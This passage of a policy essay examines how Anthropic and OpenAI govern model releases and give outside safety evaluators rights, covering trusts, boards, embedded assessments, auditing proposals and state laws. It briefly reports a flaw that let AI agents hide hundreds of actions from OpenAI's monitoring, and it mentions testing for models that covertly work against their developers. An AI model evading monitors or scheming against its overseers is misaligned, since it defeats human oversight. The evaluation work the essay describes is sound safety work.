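Owners' financial incentive to avoid a catastrophe is limited because they can't lose more than the company is worth. Suppose a release has a one in a thousand chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, but the owners of a company worth $1.5 trillion have an expected loss of at most $1.5 billion. If the release would earn them $5 billion, they would still expect to gain at least $3.5 billion, while everyone else would face an expected loss of at least $18.5 billion.

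Insurance could correct part of this, because an insurer that had to pay for a disaster would charge careless companies more. But CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic telling investors that a catastrophic AI accident might be too large for any single insurer, and possibly for the whole insurance industry, to cover. In the most extreme case, nobody would be left to make a claim, and thezvi remarked that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if its technology killed everyone.

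Investors who own a little of every large company have a better reason to worry about catastrophes, since an accident that wrecked the economy would damage their other holdings too. Anthropic may soon join the Nasdaq-100, an index that many funds copy, which would give it more owners of this kind. They would have very few votes to press for caution, however. The people who run AI companies would also suffer in a catastrophe, and that may well be their strongest reason for care, though it has nothing to do with revenue.

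### Who controls Anthropic

Directors could, in principle, protect people from harms that the market ignores, and Anthropic has designed its ownership partly for this purpose. It is a public benefit corporation, so its board must, as Anthropic told investors in the prospectus, balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

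This duty allows Anthropic's directors to hold back a profitable model because it could hurt strangers, and shareholders would struggle to win a lawsuit over the lost income. But the duty requires little of directors, since those who released the same model could also say they had balanced the three interests. Anthropic acknowledged in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the legal form lets directors weigh the public's interests but makes them directly accountable only to shareholders.

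Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty. Someone injured by a model can sue for the injury, but not for a failure to balance. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price, $2 million bought about 24,000 Anthropic shares. A charity worried about AI could afford that, but it would probably lose the case, because the law protects directors who were informed, had no personal interest in the matter, and made a decision that some sensible person might approve.

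Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to make up for this weakness. The trust holds a single share that carries no right to profits but lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial stake in the company and to know about subjects such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Business ethics professor Ewan Kingston notes that directors chosen by the trust have formed a majority of the board since April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

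The trust has no direct say over a release. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that it also cannot dismiss the chief executive under the powers in the prospectus. Trustees who thought Anthropic was ignoring its evaluators would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them with others who would act. That takes time, and a launch may take only days. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) reports that Anthropic's charter in 2023 also gave the trustees advance notice of certain important board decisions. This notice would help them considerably if it covered major releases.

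Anthropic's founders jointly own a company, Founder LLC, whose one special share carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Each founder still at Anthropic has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four of the seven founders can therefore outvote all other shareholders combined on these matters, although four founders together own only about 6% of the company. The arrangement ends about three years after fewer than three founders remain.

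The trust and the founders could disagree. thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees support them. Employees hold special shares that let them vote on a few such matters, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. This is a clever choice because people who have given their shares away have less to gain personally from a high price. But they may still want a high price for the sake of their charities, and most of them work for managers who would side with the founders. The Los Angeles Times considered it unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders were no longer devoted to safety.

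Outside investors seem to have lost their power to terminate Anthropic's trust. Fortune (2026) reported in June, before the new share structure, that a supermajority of the company's investors could do so. Critics had worried about this for years. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the trust existed to act against people with enormous financial incentives, and that its founding documents could easily leave it unable to. If the founders and employees now hold the power to overrule the trust, it is better protected from outside investors than from people inside Anthropic.

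Anthropic warned in the prospectus that its purpose may cost shareholders money. It said its structure could produce decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", and that it might delay or abandon opportunities. These warnings make it harder for a shareholder to complain after a delay, but they are not promises, so nobody can use them to demand one. The newsletter thezvi concluded that Anthropic was playing down how much it would give up for safety, and that it would slow its most advanced work only if the whole industry did.

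In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount Anthropic's shares because of the company's duty to the public. Investors do not seem to have minded. Five months later, Anthropic priced the shares above its planned range and sold far more than it had first offered. Buyers may have thought safety would protect their money, or they may not have expected Anthropic to give up much for it, and the sale doesn't show which.

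Protecting managers from shareholders also removes a source of caution. The investors who reportedly questioned adult mode could threaten to withhold money that OpenAI needed. A fund that objects to a dangerous product at Anthropic can sell its shares or write a letter, but it can't outvote the founders. Amazon and Google, Anthropic's largest business partners, have even less say. Each owns a stake worth more than $100 billion, but both receive shares without ordinary votes. The structure therefore makes safety depend less on market pressure and more on the judgement of the founders, the trustees and the directors they choose.

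At the time of the filing, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Both have experience running large organisations, but neither is a specialist in AI safety, so they depend heavily on staff and evaluators to explain what the tests mean. The same article reports that Anthropic used an exemption in Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors.

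### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI has a stricter rule for its directors. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, after negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The Foundation appoints and can remove the corporation's directors. Under the terms Delaware's attorney general announced, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security.

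Anthropic's directors may let safety outweigh profit, whereas OpenAI's must ignore profit when making decisions about safety. OpenAI's rule is very close to what Raz meant by an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. The rule also makes distortion easier to define, because any director who let profit affect a judgement about safety would break it.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand more safeguards or stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the corporation's, and may attend the corporation's board meetings as an observer. Anthropic's trust has no comparable power over individual models.

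Both attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's agreement in court, a public protection that Anthropic's trust lacks. But they would first have to find out that directors had taken money into account, and people seldom record that in the minutes. The Foundation could replace directors who broke the rule, but most of the same people can sit on both boards, in which case they would be judging themselves. The terms could also change. An observer quoted by Fortune said that if OpenAI's structure made a stock market listing difficult, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

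OpenAI's history is the best reason to doubt that formal powers are enough. In November 2023 its board, which had no duty to increase profits, dismissed Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. Microsoft, other investors and staff who owned valuable stakes in the company demanded his return. He was back in five days, and two of the three remaining directors who had voted to remove him resigned. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's general counsel assured worried customers and investors that the same thing could not happen there. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who had spoken to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, was less sure. She answered "Yes, I think we could" when asked whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

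OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman in 2023 but could not keep the company together without him. A safety committee that stopped a very profitable model might face similar pressure, particularly from employees whose savings are in company shares. It would be in a stronger position than the 2023 board if it could publish clear test results, because that board never gave the public a convincing explanation.

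Neither structure gives outside safety partners any rights. Anthropic's shares give votes to trustees, founders, employees and investors, but an evaluator has no vote and cannot call a meeting of the safety and risk committee. OpenAI's committee can stop a release because of an outsider's warning, but it does not have to ask for one. An evaluator can write to the directors, as the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed did in October, but the directors do not have to answer.

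## Arrangements that make outside advice harder to ignore

The mildest remedy would require a company to respond to an outside evaluator's warning, and the strongest would let the evaluator stop the release. Others would protect the evaluator's freedom to publish, time and access, or income. These remedies solve different problems, so a company could give its advisers a generous right that makes no difference in a particular dispute.

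### A duty to answer in writing

A company that must respond to every recommendation can't ignore inconvenient ones without saying so. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each developer make one senior employee formally accountable for reviewing an evaluator's findings. The developer would then publish a list of the recommendations it intends to adopt, with a plan for each, and report periodically on its progress.

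OpenAI similarly asked outside assessors to review how it had estimated the worst that a malicious user could do with gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company changed its method in response, recorded which suggestions it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

Anthropic had a comparable exchange with METR over its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the section on the danger of models automating AI research, then updated the review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR published both versions with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see what it originally criticised.

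Both exchanges were about methods and arguments, and neither threatened a valuable launch. A company advised to postpone one would have more reason to answer vaguely. It could satisfy a loosely worded duty to reply by writing "We carefully considered the council's views." A useful reply would include the company's own estimate of the risk, the evidence for it and the date. If the estimate later fell without new evidence, outsiders would have a record of the change, which they lack in nearly every known dispute.

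### A right to publish

The contract terms that OpenAI disclosed in November 2025 required assessors to get its written approval before publishing anything. Anything an assessor discovered by using an unreleased model was confidential. An assessor who found a serious fault shortly before a launch therefore needed the company's permission to warn the public. METR (2026) disclosed in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Lawyers may check only for trade secrets, but a communications department exists largely to protect the company's image.

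Evaluators had little more freedom that summer, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

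OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with Apollo Research is better. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect those conclusions, which helps because readers can't otherwise tell a harmless deletion from an important one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, says that the four companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

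A right to publish may be of little use if the assessor has to wait. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that under OpenAI's principles, developers get time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. That delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But if an assessor finished its report ten days before a launch and the company had thirty days to respond, the public would learn of the objection twenty days after the product went on sale. One solution would be to let the assessor announce before the launch that it has an unresolved objection, and publish the details later.

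### Guaranteed time and access

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer.

The investigation at OpenAI of the Hugging Face break-in was more difficult. The evaluators had six days on site and could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. One evaluator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

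Better access also makes an evaluator's warning harder to dismiss. If the evaluator has tested a model only from outside, the company can easily reply that its internal safeguards would have caught the problem. That reply is harder to make when the evaluator has tested those safeguards.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar work, and to receive reasons when the developer refuses a request. They recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least once a quarter. A series of short visits would let the developer decide when the evaluator comes back.

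### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman each promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic was the first to do so, giving access to six METR staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions.

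Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Only METR is in the highest tier, and its staff have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. Anthropic's employees can talk to METR's staff much as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

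OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce, a research lab, will assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

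| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and the company's practices; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | A separate agreed task for each assessor |
| Contact with staff | Broad, apart from the excluded subjects | Apollo and Transluce speak to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Payment | METR accepts none | OpenAI's 2025 policy was to offer payment to all assessors, whatever they found; METR declines it |
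| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance; METR may dispute a redaction publicly | Confidential information; Apollo may explain the effect on its conclusions |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports; Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models; OpenAI's principles allow time for fixes first |
| End of the arrangement | Amodei promised a continuing one | Apollo's ends after four months and Transluce's after six weeks, though a second Transluce assessment may follow |
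| Objection to a release | METR can publish its assessment but can't delay the release | Assessors can report their findings but can't delay the release |

METR's work at Anthropic is more useful for holding a company to its promises, because METR can assess the company's practices as well as its models. As thezvi points out, none of OpenAI's four assessors is assigned to check whether the company follows its safety commitments. An assessor could show that a model deceives its users without learning that OpenAI had shortened a promised test to meet a launch date.

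Apollo's terms would also make such a discovery hard to publish. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ended a test early because the product had to ship. Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from published gossip, but people are more likely to mention a commercial motive in conversation than to write it in a technical log.

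Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging service. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers the company dismissed in October, said he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access after Altman had promised far more. The published terms support his complaint, although he has a grievance against OpenAI.

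The agreements also vary widely in how independent the outside assessors are. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, which makes Goodfire look more like a contractor than an auditor. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's help may still make the models safer, but the public has less reason to trust a favourable verdict from an assessor that the company might have bought.

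Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison somewhat overstates METR's power, since a bank can't send its examiners away and the regulator can punish the bank, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people couldn't audit a leading AI developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

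### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI both chose their own evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes continuing to rely on a private market of commercial and nonprofit auditors, but regulating it. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, use standard terms that prevent developers from shopping for a lenient verdict, and wait before moving to or from a job in the industry. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

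Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke the accreditation of auditors who do poor work. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron and other accounting scandals. Auditors would then have to worry about losing their accreditation as well as losing a client. The arrangement would work best if the board could repeat some of the tests, as the researchers in Gujarat repeated auditors' readings.

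The paper also defines four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At the highest, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, so even a fully independent auditor may have to trust some of what the company says.

Charnock and colleagues focus on what evaluators can do once a developer has let them in. They want developers to start hosting assessments now, with the evaluator's independence written into the terms beforehand. This is quicker than building a new regulatory system, but developers would still largely decide whom to invite.

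Kalkar and colleagues argue that treating embedded assessment on the developer's terms as normal is a serious mistake because it will make evaluation serve developers more than the public. Under their plan, a public or standalone body would decide which groups qualify as independent verification organisations, which are licensed to check whether an AI system meets set requirements. They also want to separate payers from evaluators by collecting money in a fund and distributing it to qualified evaluators.

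Such a fund wouldn't need much money by the industry's standards. A levy of 0.05% on Anthropic's annualised revenue of $81 billion and OpenAI's of roughly $50 billion would raise about $65 million a year, close to what METR recently raised in six months.

If the companies could choose from the list of qualified evaluators, though, they could still pick the most lenient ones. If two of five qualified evaluators would put a model's risk below the company's limit, the company can hire one of those two. If the fund instead picks one evaluator at random, the chance of a favourable report is 40%. If it picks two, the chance that both are favourable is 10% (2/5 × 1/4).

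Random assignment removes the company's influence over which evaluators are chosen, but doesn't make them more accurate. If the true risk is below the limit, the three stricter evaluators are wrong, and assigning two at random will usually produce a false alarm. Evaluators should therefore explain their disagreements instead of just voting. Random assignment also needs several organisations that can do the same job. There may be enough to test whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, but few know how to investigate thousands of AI agents working inside a company.

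All three groups have some stake in the market they describe. *Frontier AI Auditing* has contributors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which now assess OpenAI, and the paper on independent verification comes partly from organisations that evaluate AI. Their involvement is unsurprising because they know the subject, but people who evaluate AI for a living may overestimate the value of evaluation, so their proposals deserve the same scrutiny as a developer's.

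### The power to delay or block a release

A developer can still overrule an evaluator who is independent and well paid. Charnock and colleagues propose taking serious or unresolved concerns first to the developer's board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and then to a government agency if that fails. OpenAI's committee can already stop a release. If it also had to vote on an evaluator's formal objection before the launch, the evaluator could force a decision without having a veto.

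Giving outside advisers the right to impose a short delay would go further. Suppose a two-week delay costs a company $500 million and might prevent an accident that would do $10 billion of damage. The delay is worthwhile for society as a whole if it has more than a 5% chance of preventing the accident. But if the company would bear only $1.5 billion of the damage, it would gain financially from delaying only if that chance exceeded one in three. When the chance is between 5% and one in three, advisers could use this right to impose a worthwhile delay that the company would have no financial reason to choose.

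An evaluator with a veto would not have to persuade anyone. A veto is most justified when the possible harm is enormous and irreversible. But an evaluator has more to fear from approving a dangerous product than from blocking a useful one, so it would tend to say no too often. Drug regulators have the same incentive, but the law requires them to weigh benefits against risks, and companies can appeal to the courts. A private evaluator with a veto would need similar rules, and would then be acting as a regulator.

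### What California, New York and Illinois require

No state has given outside evaluators a veto. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. OpenAI's document for this purpose, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how the company assesses and reduces those risks. Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its published commitments, although the company writes those commitments itself.

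In September 2026 California also passed SB 813, which lets organisations earn official designation as independent verification organisations by showing their expertise, independence and methods. Kalkar and colleagues note that the law doesn't require any developer to use one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. OpenAI takes in that much about every ten minutes, so publicity from a violation would probably hurt it more than the fine.

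Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, goes furthest. It requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. From 2028, a large developer must also "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of its compliance with these requirements. An auditor might discover that a company had skipped an outside review it had promised, and no evaluator's contract at OpenAI currently covers checking for this.

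But the audit tests whether the company complied with the law, not whether it was wise to release a particular model. A company that asked for advice, recorded it and rejected it could pass. The developer also hires the auditor, much as factories did under the old system in Gujarat. Connecticut's pilot programme is better in this respect because the state can select up to five organisations to assess AI systems against its own risk standards.

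None of these laws requires a company to follow an outside adviser's advice. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress, would require assessments every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce, but it has not passed. States can also sue after something goes wrong. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what it called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. If the state wins, companies may take warnings more seriously, because an ignored warning would count against them in a later lawsuit.

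### What stronger rights cost

Companies have good reason to fear leaks, because an evaluator who works at two developers learns secrets that each would want from the other. METR now has staff inside both Anthropic and OpenAI's assessment programmes. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, supervising them, limiting what they take off site and making them wait before joining a competitor. At OpenAI, the researchers from METR and Redwood had escorts and used company devices that never left the building. These precautions are tolerable, but an escort may discourage an employee from speaking frankly.

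Every assessment takes time from engineers who might otherwise fix the problems. Standard contracts and a permanent liaison would save some of that time. The shortage of qualified people is harder to fix, because developers can pay them far more than a nonprofit can. Relying on a few evaluators is also risky, since a gap in METR's methods could leave the same danger undetected at several companies.

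Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, doubts that the field is ready for auditing. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. An accountant can check a company's books against accepted rules, but an AI auditor may only be able to offer an informed opinion. Cotra would therefore have companies publish more of the evidence so that many researchers can debate it, which would help outsiders spot a bad judgement. Some evidence is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, and embedded evaluators are most useful for examining it.

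Advisers can have agendas too. They may depend on donors who fear AI, or they may hope to sell the developer other services. Using several evaluators with different backers would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

All the voluntary remedies are limited by a company's freedom to stop consulting its advisers. Suppose a developer consults advisers on 100 launches a year and changes 20 of them in response. It then gives the advisers a right to delay launches, but consults them on only 30, of which it changes 15. The advisers now influence a larger share of the launches they review, but fewer launches in total. A duty to consult would prevent this if it were clear which products it covered. Without such a duty, advisers may do more good with a modest right that companies will grant than with a stronger one that companies avoid.

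### Adult mode under each remedy

A duty to answer in writing would have applied in January 2026, when OpenAI told its well-being council that it was going ahead with erotica in ChatGPT. The company would have had to explain why an age check that passed about 12% of minors as adults was good enough, or how much better it needed to be before launch. It could have defended adults' freedom and pointed out that it had excluded images. The reply might not have changed the plan, but it would have shown whether OpenAI had an answer on emotional dependence. In March, when the company said it wanted long-term research on that subject before proceeding, anyone could have used the reply to ask what it had learned since January.

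If the council had had a right to publish, it could have made its objection public about two months before the Wall Street Journal did. Investors and customers would have read a signed argument instead of an anonymous remark about a "sexy suicide coach". Nobody has established that publicity contributed to the halt, but if it did, the halt might have come sooner. Members would probably also have had to agree on exactly what they objected to, and OpenAI might have found a more careful statement easier to act on.

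Time and access would have helped most with the factual dispute over minors. Outside researchers could have tested the age check on 1,000 teenagers whose ages they had verified. If the true error rate was 12%, a random sample of that size would normally have measured it to within about two percentage points. Studying dependence would have taken much longer, probably several months with adult volunteers. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm among the risks that auditors should cover. But OpenAI's November 2026 agreements concentrate on the alignment and monitoring of its models, and the state laws concentrate on catastrophic risk, so it isn't clear that either would have covered adult mode.

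A common pool and assigned auditors would have changed less. OpenAI had chosen the council's members, yet they reportedly opposed the plan unanimously, so a lack of independence was not the obvious problem. An outside body might have chosen a more varied panel, with someone to represent adults who wanted the feature. It could also have assigned a separate team to test the age check, and either side would have found that team's results harder to dismiss.

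If the council had used a three-month right of delay in January, the delay would have expired in April. By then OpenAI had postponed adult mode and put it on hold for its own reasons, so the delay would not have changed the outcome. With a veto, the council could have ended the plan in January, even if OpenAI had later fixed the age check. But it is hard to imagine OpenAI giving that power to eight advisers on well-being, and if it had, it might have chosen different people or kept erotica off their agenda.
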